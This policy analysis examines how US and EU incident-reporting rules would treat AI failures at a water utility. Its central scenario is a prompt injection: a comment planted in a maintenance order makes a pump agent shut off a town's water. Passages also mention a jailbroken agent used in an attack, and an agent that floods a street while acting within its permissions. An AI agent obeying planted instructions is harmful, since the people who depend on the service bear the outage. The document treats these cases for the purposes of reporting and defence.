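The Commission's draft guidance on reporting counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, unexpected behaviour and temporary downtime as incidents or malfunctions. A system also malfunctions if it performs worse than the vendor's technical documentation says it should. Suppose the pressure model's detection rate drifts from 95% to 89%. If the vendor documented 95%, the model has clearly malfunctioned, but a vendor that documented "at least 80%" could more easily argue that it hasn't. Vendors that document lower performance could therefore have fewer malfunctions to report.

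An AI system can also cause harm indirectly. The Commission gives the example of a system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to the wrong treatment. By the same logic, the dosing adviser would be a cause of illness if staff followed its advice and people fell ill. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's later draft on classification, which doesn't count a grid forecaster that could mislead staff as high-risk because it has no direct link to the harm. The reporting rules don't cover an adviser that isn't high-risk, even if it clearly caused the illness.

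The OECD's definition of an "AI incident" has a lower threshold than the AI Act's. It covers any disruption of critical infrastructure, while the OECD's separate definition of a serious incident requires the disruption to be "serious and irreversible". The OECD also defines an "AI hazard" as an event in which an AI system was potentially harmful. None of the binding definitions has a category quite like it.

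### Six failures under six definitions

The table assumes that the utility is large enough to fall under NIS2, that its country has designated it as a critical entity, that its AI components are high-risk, and that the US rule becomes final as CISA proposed it. The CIP-008 column covers a hypothetical similar component in a protected grid control centre. The AI Act column applies only the definition, without the exemption for infrastructure that the Commission's draft would add.

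| Case | CIRCIA | CIP-008 | NIS2 | CER | AI Act | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The pressure model drifts and misses a burst main | No | No | Unclear | Yes, if enough homes lose water | Only if the delay causes serious harm | Incident, if the delay causes harm |
| 2. A silent update makes the dosing adviser recommend a wrong dose, which staff catch | No | No | Probably not | Doubtful | No | Hazard |
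| 3. Staff find tampered training data before any model uses it | Depends on how the intruder got in | Yes, if the intruder attacked a protected system | Yes, if it could have caused severe disruption | Doubtful | No | Hazard |
| 4. Injected text makes the pump agent cut the supply for six hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably left to NIS2 | Only if someone suffers serious harm | Incident |
| 5. A hosted model goes down and staff take over by hand | No | No, unless it looks suspicious | An incident, but not a significant one | No | No | Hazard at most |
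| 6. The pump agent, acting within its permissions, floods a street | No, once the utility knows the cause | No, unless it looks suspicious | Unclear | Only if the supply suffers | Yes, if the damage is serious | Incident |

The burst main is the hardest case to attribute to the AI, because the pipe would have burst anyway. Under the Commission's draft, a malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" wouldn't have happened without it. Suppose the main loses 50 litres a second. With a working model, a crew closes the valve after 20 minutes, and 60 cubic metres escape. Without an alert, the crew relies on residents to report the leak and closes the valve after three hours, and 540 cubic metres escape. The missed alert accounts for the extra 480 cubic metres, so if only that later water reached a cellar, the model indirectly caused the damage there. Under CER, the utility can skip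 this calculation and count the homes without water.

The wrong dose may not have to be reported, because a staff member noticed it. NIS2 separately defines near misses as events that could have compromised a system but didn't, and operators may report them voluntarily. The utility could also argue that no essential service was in danger because the check worked. Yet this case may matter more to other water utilities than the other cases do, since the same update probably reached all the vendor's customers and some of them may not check the dose.

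The tampered training data is more than a near miss because the intruder has already altered it. Under CIRCIA, persistent access to a system typically counts as a substantial loss of confidentiality, and access through a compromised supplier is reportable even without further damage. If a contractor with valid access changed a few old readings, the loss of integrity may be too small to report. If someone tampered with public data before the language model's developer collected it, the utility probably has no duty to report, because its own systems were never involved.

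The injected text is the clearest case of a reportable incident, provided an outsider planted it to do harm and the utility had not set the PLC limits that would have kept one pump running. The words "without lawful authority" apply to jeopardising the system, not just to logging in, so planting the text should be enough even though nobody stole a password or got through a firewall. If a contractor had copied the sentence from another job by mistake, the same six-hour cut would probably not be reportable under CIRCIA.

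The fallback keeps the hosted model's outage below the reporting thresholds. CISA gives the example of a small hospital that must report because ransomware at the company managing its medical records forces it to stop operating. A utility would likewise have to report an attack on the cloud company hosting the model if it couldn't dose chlorine without the model, but not if trained staff could use printed dosing tables.

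Of these cases, the flooded street depends most on AI-specific rules. The agent used its own account and sent commands it was allowed to send, so there was no intruder, and the water supply may not have been interrupted. NIS2 might apply because of the damage to other people, but only if a bad decision by an untampered agent "compromises" a service. If NIS2 doesn't apply, the remaining law to consider is the AI Act.

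Even there, the damage has to be serious. Under the Commission's draft, serious damage leaves property unfit for its purpose, and the repair cost or loss in value should exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a €20,000 car, that is €1,000, so the flood would have to do something like ruin the engine, not just wet the carpet. The vendor may also argue that the utility caused the flood. The draft excludes incidents due to unexpected user errors, and installing a bigger inlet pump without recalculating the guard's setting was arguably such an error.

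### Recorded cases from 2025 and 2026

News about AI and infrastructure often mixes failures of AI components with attacks by intruders who used AI, and the intruders get most of the attention. Infosecurity Magazine reported on 9 November 2026 that a jailbroken AI agent, one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, had run a two-week attack on a European telecoms company. The agent was the attacker's tool, so rules based on the presence of an intruder can cover such an attack like any other intrusion.

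There is very little public documentation of AI components failing inside plants. The Commission's examples are hypothetical, and CISA illustrates its proposed rule with conventional attacks. Neither cites a documented case in which a utility's own AI drifted, gave dangerous advice or moved equipment wrongly.

The official count of grid incidents reveals almost nothing about AI malfunctions, because operators don't have to report those. NERC received a single report of a qualifying incident under CIP-008 for 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC: Cyber Event Reports Continued Decline in 2025*, and the industry's information-sharing centre received fewer incident reports than in any other year on record. These low numbers might reflect good security, a narrow definition or both. If 100 control centres each had two AI malfunctions a year and one suffered an attack, the official count would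 include only one of the 201 incidents.

New data collection won't necessarily change this. Mascellino reports that on CISA's revised reporting form, released in November 2026, respondents indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat. None of these categories describes a model that has lost accuracy. A utility can still report a malfunction voluntarily, but it has little reason to disclose its mistakes.

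The reporting rules would have missed most serious AI failures even if there had been dozens, so the lack of reports does not show that AI components rarely fail. There may have been few serious failures, because few operators let AI control equipment.

### When a disruption is "irreversible"

Of these rules, only the AI Act requires reports under a definition that clearly includes malfunctions. How much it adds for infrastructure depends on how the Commission interprets Article 73, starting with the word "irreversible".

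A disruption has to be both serious and irreversible. The Commission treats a disruption as serious if, for example, it threatens lives, destroys key infrastructure or disrupts social and economic activity. To judge whether it is irreversible, the draft lists several signs:

- it requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, or destroys specialised equipment that isn't readily available
- it contaminates water, soil or air
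- it destroys essential records that nobody can reliably restore
- it permanently disables a critical node, such as a power substation, that would take years to replace
- it destroys a satellite or other asset in space

Few failures at a waterworks would meet this test. A six-hour water cut is reversible because service returns once the pumps restart. A grid agent that left a region without power for a week would cause a serious disruption, but not an irreversible one if engineers then restored everything. The vendor would have to report it only if the blackout also killed or seriously injured someone, badly damaged property or the environment, or breached fundamental rights. A week without power would probably do at least one of these, though proving it could take longer than restoring the supply.

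The draft lists contamination of water as a sign of irreversibility. But if the dosing adviser's bad advice let bacteria into the mains, the utility might flush the pipes and have clean water again in three days. That disruption could count as irreversible while a seven-day blackout doesn't. It is also unclear how much rebuilding the Commission has in mind. Replacing four metres of burst main is routine work that the word "irreversible" wouldn't normally cover.

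This word comes from the Act, so the Commission's guidance can't delete it. A high bar also has some merit, because authorities that receive a report on every outage will read none of them carefully. The Commission expects an initial report even when a vendor doesn't yet know whether the damage is permanent, so doubtful cases should at least come to an authority's attention.

### The exemption for infrastructure

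The Commission's draft concludes, in its chapter on other reporting laws, that the reporting duty for AI in the listed infrastructure sectors "only applies to the violation of fundamental rights". The draft limits the duty because operators in these sectors already report incidents under NIS2 and CER.

The draft gives two examples of incidents that would remain reportable. In one, a load-shedding system, which decides whose power to cut during a shortage, uses a stand-in for household income and systematically cuts off poorer areas. In the other, a maintenance model ranks pipe replacements by a factor that correlates with ethnicity, so disadvantaged groups wait longer for safe water. But if the load-shedding system wrongly blacked out the entire city, rich and poor alike, the AI Act would not require its vendor to report it, even if people died.

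This conclusion doesn't follow from the wording of the Act. Article 73(9) limits reporting to fundamental-rights breaches for listed high-risk systems from "providers that are subject to" EU laws with equivalent reporting duties. The draft paraphrases this as a rule about systems, not providers, that are subject to such laws. The change is substantial because NIS2 and CER impose duties on organisations, not AI systems, and the organisation with the duty is usually the utility rather than the vendor.

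In the same passage, the Commission exempts banks and government bodies only "insofar as these bodies are obliged to report" under the other law. The draft sets no such condition for vendors of infrastructure AI.

The exemption also conflicts with the draft's own chapter on irreversible disruption. Under that chapter, a vendor who learns that a customer has reported an AI-related disruption under NIS2 should also treat it as a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible. With the exemption in place, this advice would have little use, though it could still apply to high-risk AI from another category that disrupted infrastructure.

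The Commission's classification draft of May 2026 limits high-risk infrastructure AI to critical entities, which are the organisations that CER covers. The exemption would therefore cover almost all high-risk infrastructure AI.

### Whether the vendor would report to anyone

The gap depends on what kind of company supplied the AI.

| Supplier | Under the draft guidance | Under the wording of Article 73(9) |
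|---|---|---|
| A software vendor outside NIS2 | Reports only fundamental-rights breaches | Reports every serious incident |
| A vendor with NIS2 duties of its own | Reports only fundamental-rights breaches | Depends on whether those duties are "equivalent" |
| A utility that built its own AI | Reports only fundamental-rights breaches under the AI Act, and other incidents under NIS2 or CER | The same, if those duties are "equivalent" |

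The situation in the middle row is more common than it may seem. Machinery manufacturing and cloud computing are both NIS2 sectors, so the vendors of the pump agent and the dosing adviser may each have NIS2 duties. But those duties concern disruptions to the vendor's own services. If the pump agent floods a customer's street, the pump manufacturer's factory keeps running, so the manufacturer has nothing to report under NIS2. Treating the manufacturer's duty as equivalent would create the same gap as the draft does. A better reading is that a duty is equivalent only if it would cover the incident in question.

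Under the draft, the vendor would probably not have to report the flooded street to any authority. The Cyber Resilience Act would require the vendor to report it only if an attacker had caused the flood.

The utility might still report the flood under NIS2, if the definition covers it, or under CER, if the supply was disrupted. Another article of the AI Act also requires it to tell the vendor and the market surveillance authority, which polices products, about serious incidents. The draft doesn't explain whether the exemption removes that duty. If it does, the authority may never learn of the flood. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that this authority can order a recall or take the product off the market. A cybersecurity team that receives a NIS2 report mainly helps the reporting utility and warns others about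 attacks.

Latham & Watkins describe the exemption as a simplified regime for sectors with equivalent duties, and there is a good case for simplification. After a serious failure, a utility's few experts should be restoring the water supply instead of filing separate reports on the same event with three authorities. NIS2 is also broader in one respect, because it covers temporary disruptions and some disruptions that have not yet occurred. An authority that wants to know about AI failures could get those reports from the authorities that already receive them instead of asking for new ones.

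This argument is convincing when one company has both duties, such as a utility that built its own AI. It is much weaker when the vendor and the utility are separate companies, because their reports would contain different facts and so would hardly be duplicates. The utility knows that the tank overflowed at 3 a.m., while the vendor knows that it changed the agent's instructions the week before and that 40 other utilities received the same change.

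The exemption isn't final. The Commission took comments until 7 November 2025, and the draft still has placeholders where examples should go. In it, the Commission also promises to explain later how the AI Act's reporting fits with other laws, including the Cyber Resilience Act. According to Latham & Watkins, the final version was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Since the high-risk duties for infrastructure now start in December 2027, the delay has probably done little harm so far.

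Part of the draft is out of date. It keeps full reporting for AI in machinery and other regulated products, but the 2026 amendment has since moved most of the regulation of AI in machinery to the machinery law. The Commission will have to revisit that chapter. When it does, it could close the gap for infrastructure without new legislation by restoring the word "providers" and exempting only companies that must report the same incident under another law.

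## Who reports, to whom, and what a report must contain

Suppose the pump agent's six-hour supply cut happens on a Monday. At 7:00, a comment that an outsider planted in a maintenance order causes the agent to stop every pump. By 7:20, plant staff know the town is losing water, so they disconnect the agent and begin restarting the pumps by hand. They have to refill the pipes slowly to avoid bursting them, and the last homes get water again at 13:00. At 15:00, somebody reads the order, finds the comment and suspects an attack.

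The table compares a US utility with an EU utility subject to NIS2, assuming that CIRCIA takes effect as CISA proposed it.

| When | US utility (CIRCIA) | EU utility (NIS2) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7:20, staff see the outage | No deadline yet, unless they already suspect an attack | The clock starts |
| Monday 15:00, staff find the comment | The clock starts | Same clock, but the utility now suspects an attack |
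| Tuesday 7:20 | – | Early warning due |
| Thursday 7:20 | – | Fuller notification due |
| Thursday 15:00 | Report to CISA due | – |
| A month after the fuller notification | – | Final report due |
| Whenever the utility learns something substantially new | Supplemental report | An update if the authority asks for one |

### The American deadlines

Under CIRCIA, an operator must report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a reportable incident has occurred. Staff who see stopped pumps at 7:20 may well blame a software fault, so the 72 hours probably don't start until they find the comment, which is likely to take longer if the model is opaque. If it took them three days, the report could arrive six days after the town lost its water.

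The deadline for reporting a ransom payment is shorter, at 24 hours after the payment. If the attacker had also locked the utility's servers and the utility had paid at noon on Wednesday, it would have to report the payment by noon on Thursday, three hours before the main report is due.

At CISA's town halls in June, participants objected that they wouldn't know enough after 72 hours. CISA answered that an operator can report what it knows and add the rest in supplemental reports, according to Fein and colleagues. That suits AI failures fairly well. The first report might describe only the outage and the planted comment, and a later one might add the results of rerunning the agent with and without the comment.

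None of this is binding yet. CISA missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule, as Mascellino notes. The White House began reviewing the rule on 1 October 2026 and can take up to 90 days, until 30 December. CISA had apparently not published the rule by early December. Until it does, a US water utility that reports the supply cut to CISA does so voluntarily.

The rule may also be hard to enforce in much of the water sector. CISA's proposal covers water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, but AMWA, an association of large public water agencies, points out that the statute prohibits CISA from enforcing the reporting requirements against state and local government bodies. Cities own many American waterworks, so CISA couldn't do much if a city ignored the 72-hour deadline.

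### The European deadlines

Under NIS2, the utility reports to a national cybersecurity response team or another authority its country has chosen. In the early warning, due within 24 hours, the utility only has to say whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of severity and impact, along with any technical signs of a compromise. The final report describes the incident in detail, including its likely root cause and what the utility has done about it. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the utility sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of dealing with the incident.

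The European reporting period starts when the utility becomes aware of a significant incident. An outage is obvious before its cause is, so in this case the European period starts almost eight hours before the American one. The response team should also reply within 24 hours where possible and give advice if the utility asks for it, so reporting early helps the utility somewhat.

The AI Act adds a second chain if the cut seriously harms somebody, such as a patient whose home dialysis depends on tap water. The utility is the "deployer" in the Act's terms. If the pump agent is high-risk, the utility must immediately inform the vendor first, and then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The vendor has to report to that authority once it has established that the agent probably caused the harm, and no later than:

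- 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident in general
- 10 days if somebody died
- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

Hardly any water outage would therefore fall under the shortest deadline. If the Commission keeps the exemption proposed in its draft guidance, the vendor would not have to report the patient's injury at all.

The Act doesn't require the vendor to tell the model developer about the incident. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must themselves report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but they can report only those they hear about. Here the developer would depend on the pump vendor, which may prefer not to disclose the problem.

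American law has no equivalent reporting chain for AI products. Fein and colleagues advise companies to require prompt notice in their vendor contracts, which is harder for a small utility than for a law firm's large clients.

### Complaints about duplicate reports

Industry's main complaint about incident reporting is that one event can require several reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has held a series of panels on this, and its *Cybersecurity Regulations* (March 2026) summarises a discussion among seven representatives, one of them from the water sector. One participant's regulator already wanted a report within an hour, and CIRCIA's 72-hour report was still to come. Another said, "We want to spend time responding to an incident instead of checking boxes". Several added that small organisations often lack staff who know how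 to meet the reporting requirements.

A later panel, in July 2026, had two members each from energy, finance and healthcare. According to *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an account of the panel by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, the energy members named eight federal rules that they considered duplicative or conflicting. Both energy members represented associations of investor-owned utilities and competitive suppliers, so municipal and cooperative utilities had no representative. GAO attributed most of the energy complaints to "a few" members, by which it meant one or two. But electric, gas, oil and water groups made much the same complaint on the record at CISA's town halls.

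The amount of duplication varies by sector. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (July 2026) counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations, 48 of which require incident reports.

| Sector | Cybersecurity regulations | Of which require incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Financial services | 19 | 15 |
| Transportation | 22 | 11 |
| Energy | 19 | 2 |
| Nuclear | 3 | 1 |
| Water | Not listed | Not listed |

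The count relied partly on keyword searches, and GAO warns that it may have missed some rules. Companies may also have to follow rules that apply to all sectors, and a power company may own a pipeline that falls under the transport rules. While a bank may have to file too many reports, the fictional water utility has to file too few. State drinking-water rules may require it to report the loss of pressure, but that report need not mention an AI agent.

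Even on the grid, preparing for reports seems to be more of a burden than filing them. Ampyx Cyber cites NERC's count of 16 reports in the first four years of the current CIP-008 standard, or about four a year across most of North America.

To limit duplicate reporting, CIRCIA exempts an operator from reporting to CISA if it must send another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar schedule and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. But CISA's proposal didn't identify any existing rule that would qualify, and CISA didn't promise at the town halls to loosen the test. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was more optimistic in September, saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). The record so far is discouraging,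 since GAO found that by May 2026 the Department of Homeland Security had not reported any progress on its 2023 recommendation that agencies share one definition of a reportable incident.

Grid operators may submit their CIP-008 reports on the form that the Department of Energy already uses for electrical emergencies, so they can meet both sets of reporting rules with one form.

### The EU's single entry point

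In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under several laws, including NIS2, CER and the data protection regulation. A company would file once, and the system would pass the report to each authority. The proposal didn't cover reports of serious incidents under the AI Act.

The member states' negotiating position of October 2026 is weaker. It would give each country its own entry point and the EU level only an information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees on its own position.

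For a utility that serves one town, a national entry point is as good as a European one, and probably better if its staff know the local water system. The change matters more to a pump vendor with customers in ten countries. Because the plan never covered AI Act reports, the utility's account of the outage and the vendor's account of the agent could still go to different authorities.

### Whether the forms capture AI failures

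Respondents using CISA's revised reporting form of November 2026 now describe what they saw in the terms of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, to help CISA recognise when attacks on different organisations belong to the same campaign. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that filing requires no account and that CISA estimates a report takes 30 minutes, including the time to gather the information.

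The supply cut was an attack, but it fits badly into the form's categories (malware, attempts to trick people, hacking and insider threats). The planted comment contained no malicious code, and it tricked a model rather than a person. If the attacker planted the same comment at three utilities, one might choose "hacking", another "attempts to trick people", and the third "insider threat" because the order came from a contractor's account. The form's purpose is to connect such cases, but inconsistent categories could hide the connection. MITRE lists prompt injection as a technique in ATLAS, its separate catalogue for attacks on AI.

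Neither Pogorelec nor Mascellino mentions a question about AI components among the changes. It would help a lot to ask whether an AI component contributed and, if so, which product and model version. CISA could then search for other reports about the same product.

The 30-minute estimate also looks optimistic. It may be about right for a stolen password, but finding out which version of the agent was running and what it had read could take days if the vendor is slow to answer.

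In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026), Jason Healey cites the federal government's own count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting incidents, with only three of 22 agencies accepting another agency's form. He thinks harmonisation will fail until governments decide what they want each report for, because the purpose should determine both the deadline and the questions.

A report of an AI failure that is meant to warn the vendor's other customers has to arrive within hours, but it can be two lines long, giving only the product, the version and the planted sentence. If the authority is deciding whether the product is safe to sell, it can wait a month for the report, but it needs nearly everything the utility and the vendor know. A 72-hour report about malware and hacking serves neither purpose very well. Harmonising the existing forms wouldn't fix this, because a single form with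 no question about AI would leave every agency with the same gap.

### What an investigator would need

The facts that explain an AI failure are spread across several companies. The table shows who would normally hold them for the pump agent, which runs on the utility's own server, and for the hosted dosing adviser.

| Fact | Why it matters | Pump agent | Dosing adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Without it, nobody can rerun the decision | Utility, which has the files | Developer; the vendor knows only which version it requested |
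| Inputs and outputs | They include the planted comment and the commands that followed | Utility, if it kept logs | Vendor and cloud company; the utility has what appeared on screen |
| Permissions | They show whether the agent exceeded its limits or the limits were too wide | Utility, in the account and PLC settings | Vendor, for the data the adviser can read |
| Recent changes | A new prompt or tool may explain a sudden change in behaviour | Vendor, plus the utility's approval records | Vendor and developer |
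| Override record | It shows when staff or the PLC stepped in, and whether that worked | Utility | Utility, if it records both the recommended and the entered dose |
| Same failure elsewhere | One case may be bad luck, but ten point to the product | Vendor | Vendor and developer |

The utility holds most of what an investigator needs to know about the pump agent, but little about the dosing adviser beyond the final events of an incident. A report about a hosted model that comes only from the utility will therefore lack detail, however well designed the form is.

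Some of these records may disappear before anyone asks for them. The AI Act requires both the vendor and the utility to keep the automatic logs they control from a high-risk system for at least six months. CISA's proposed rule would require an operator to preserve logs and other evidence for two years after its last report on the incident, but not to create records it never had. A utility that never logged what the pump agent read would therefore still comply.

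The cost of storage does not justify keeping incomplete logs. If the agent makes a decision every five minutes and each log entry takes up 20 kilobytes, including all the text the agent read, the log grows by 288 × 20 kilobytes ≈ 5.8 megabytes a day. Two years of entries take up about 4.2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Getting a vendor to build a product that records its inputs is harder.

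Town hall participants worried that detailed reports would fill a government database with their system designs and unrepaired weaknesses. A report on the pump agent, for example, could include the exact sentence that made it stop the pumps, which would probably work at other utilities until the vendor fixed the agent. CISA could send the sentence to the vendor at once and give everyone else only the product and version.

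### Restoring the water without destroying the evidence

When the water supply fails, staff want to get it running again, and the quickest repair can destroy evidence of what went wrong. Reinstalling the agent, restoring last month's settings or letting the vendor push an update would replace the software or settings an investigator would want to examine.

The AI Act requires a vendor to investigate after a serious incident, but the vendor must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It does not need their permission and can proceed once it has notified them. The rule applies to the vendor, not the utility, and does not prevent plant staff from disconnecting the agent and running the pumps by hand.

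In most cases the two aims barely conflict, provided staff do things in the right order:

1. Disconnect the agent from the pump controllers, but leave its server switched on, because some of the evidence may exist only in memory.
2. Run the pumps by hand until the supply is back.
3. Copy the model files, prompts, settings, logs and the maintenance order.
4. Let the vendor test and repair the agent.

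Copying a 60-gigabyte model takes five minutes at 200 megabytes per second, and staff can do it after the water is back. If an intruder might still be on the server, staff can unplug its network cable and leave the power on. If saving evidence would delay restoring the water, the water should come first.

The conflict is greater when other customers are at risk. Suppose 40 other utilities run the same agent with the same weakness. The vendor should repair those installations the same day, and the rule allows this as long as the vendor informs the authorities first. Exempting urgent repairs from the rule would defeat its purpose, because a repair can destroy evidence as thoroughly as a test. A vendor could still argue for that exemption, since the rule's wording restricts only investigations.

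Hosted models are the main problem. If the developer responds to an incident by replacing the model behind the dosing adviser, every customer may lose access to the old version at once. The developer usually isn't the provider of the high-risk system, so the rule doesn't bind it, and the utility has no model files to copy. Unless a contract requires the developer to keep the replaced version for a while, an investigator may have only the logs.

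### Voluntary sharing and near misses

Many AI failures, including the wrong chlorine dose that staff caught in time, fall outside every mandatory reporting rule. Authorities will learn of these failures only if someone reports them voluntarily.

Two American schemes already invite such reports. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook on how AI developers, vendors and users can share information about AI-related security incidents and weaknesses with the agency and its partners. Since October 2024 MITRE has run an AI incident-sharing initiative, in which contributors submit incidents and receive anonymised accounts of incidents submitted by others. Both schemes grew out of cybersecurity, so the wrong dose, which involved no attacker, fits neither well. It is unclear how many infrastructure operators take part.

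On 7 December 2026, the White House told regulators to review their policies immediately and look for ways to encourage voluntary sharing of cybersecurity information, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026).

A caught error is worth reporting because other utilities may have missed it. Suppose the silent update that led the dosing adviser to recommend a wrong dose reached 300 utilities, and staff at 270 of them noticed. The other 30 would put the wrong amount of chlorine into their water. A report from any one of the 270 could have prompted a warning to those 30, but each had already solved its own problem and had no duty to tell anyone.

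Aviation learned from a crash that warnings about incidents need to reach other companies. In December 1974, a TWA jet flew into a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an approach clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

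The US aviation regulator then set up a scheme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 they have sent their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names before sharing anything. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not after an accident or a crime. The scheme now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

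Denmark provides more direct evidence of what makes people report. Until 2001, its air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year. A new law then made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and protected those who reported promptly from punishment. In the first year, controllers filed more than 900. Near misses can hardly have become 60 times more common, so nearly all of the new reports must describe events that controllers used to keep to themselves. The law made all three changes at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed, and more reports don't necessarily mean safer flights.

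Infrastructure operators already have some of these protections. According to Fein and colleagues, CIRCIA exempts reports from freedom-of-information requests, preserves legal privilege, and bars regulators from using a report's contents for enforcement. CISA can also protect voluntary reports from disclosure, and under NIS2, notifying doesn't in itself increase an operator's liability.

Unlike the aviation schemes, these protections cover the company rather than the person who reports. The employee who spotted the wrong dose may need approval from a manager and a lawyer before telling anyone outside, and the vendor's contract may forbid it. Fear of where the information will end up also persists, and Ampyx Cyber observes that it is part of the reason some grid operators disclose only what the rules require.

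The best match for the aviation model would be a body that can't fine anyone, accepts short reports from individual staff, removes names from them, and quickly alerts the vendor and its other customers. The water and electricity sectors already have information-sharing centres that could take this on, but they would need some of the few people who understand both AI and industrial equipment.

### What frontier developers have to report

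Some American states have passed laws requiring incident reports from AI developers, at the top of the supply chain. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful "frontier" models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

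These laws are written for catastrophes. In California, critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's files or a loss of control over a model, if either results in death or injury. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition does not cover a model that follows a planted sentence in a maintenance order, even if a town loses its water for six hours, or a model that gives slightly worse dosing advice after an update.

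Infrastructure operators probably wouldn't learn about qualifying incidents from these reports, which California exempts from its public records law. The state's emergency office will publish an annual summary from 2027, but its figures will be anonymised and combined, so a utility couldn't tell whether the model behind its dosing adviser was involved. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to warn their business customers. If somebody stole the adviser's model and used it to work out which planted sentences it obeys, the utility would most likely learn of the theft from its vendor or the news.

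## What operators should be required to do

The utility can't count on warnings from the companies behind its AI, so it has to find many problems itself. People disagree about how much of that work the law should demand. Some think regulators can interpret existing security rules to cover AI, and others want voluntary guidance first. Those who favour new binding duties disagree about whether to put them mainly on operators or on vendors and model developers.

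### Reading existing rules to include AI

More people act on this view than argue for it in print. NIST left AI out of the listed changes in its September draft on OT security, but it hasn't said that AI needs no special treatment, so the omission is weak evidence of a policy. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report by the OT Cyber Coalition based on roundtables with nearly 70 participants, also starts with baseline cybersecurity. It recommends strengthening that baseline, using AI to defend plants, and increasing resilience during disruptions, mainly because attackers now use AI.

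The best argument for relying on existing rules is speed. The pump agent is software with an account on a server, and a regulator can already penalise a power company for controlling such accounts poorly. A new law would take years and would also add to the cybersecurity rules that operators already find duplicative.

Regulators can interpret existing rules to cover network separation, access control and logging, but they would need new wording for model changes and for malfunctions not caused by an attacker. Retraining a model can't sensibly be read as a security patch, and a model's loss of accuracy isn't an act "without lawful authority".

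### Voluntary guidance first

US federal agencies have mostly relied on voluntary guidance. In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework that divided responsibilities for AI in infrastructure among cloud companies, model developers, operators, civil society and government. An advisory board that included the heads of several AI companies helped write it. After the change of administration in January 2025, the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees, and NIST now leads the work.

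NIST plans to adapt its general AI risk framework to critical infrastructure in a document called a profile. According to the concept note by Sheh and Stanley, the profile will point operators to suitable practices, then help them explain their needs to developers and suppliers. It should offer steps for organisations at any level of AI expertise and allow for old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources. In one of the note's examples, engineers check whether a plant monitoring system is operating outside the conditions in which they verified it. Catching drift in the pressure model requires roughly the same check.

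No draft of the profile seems to have appeared. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated on 30 September 2026, still listed only the concept note. Interested people can join a mailing list and an online chat through NIST's *Concept Note* page. The profile's parent document, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, dates from January 2023 and is itself voluntary. On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, so a profile based on the old version will probably need adjusting before anyone can use it.

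Guidance has an advantage while so few operators have experience with AI agents, because a binding rule could lock in a wrong guess that an agency could correct in a guide. But guidance isn't necessarily quick, since eight months have passed since the concept note, and it helps mainly operators with time to read it. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's CSET, lists resource disparities between operators among its main findings.

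Operators also have to work out how each guide relates to the rules they must follow. The Department of Energy published a voluntary cloud security profile for the energy sector on 1 December. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026) notes that the department's profile mentions NERC's mandatory CIP standards only once.

### Binding duties for operators

*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), argues that safeguards have to come soon because changing AI systems after operators depend on them could be prohibitively costly. It compares the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. This argument supports binding rules only if operators wouldn't act soon enough voluntarily. In a Nozomi Networks survey, only 11.9% of respondents had formally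 mapped which AI decisions could affect physical processes, which suggests that many wouldn't.

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require operators of high-risk AI to follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and suspend its use if it seems dangerous.

Tom Alrich proposes a much shorter rulebook in Energy Central's *AI and Critical Infrastructure*. He used to expect detailed rules on matters like model training but now thinks four are enough:

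1. An AI model may advise a person but never make an operational decision.
2. The person faces no time limit after which the model decides.
3. The model may not object if the person makes no decision.
4. No policy may oblige the person to accept the model's recommendation.

Relays and PLCs would keep making the decisions that take milliseconds. The rules on time limits and company policy are good because approval given under pressure is a weak check. But none of the four rules helps with staff who accept the advice out of habit. The ban on operational decisions also applies equally to a language model that runs pumps and a small, well-tested model that trims a valve.

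### The bright-line proposal

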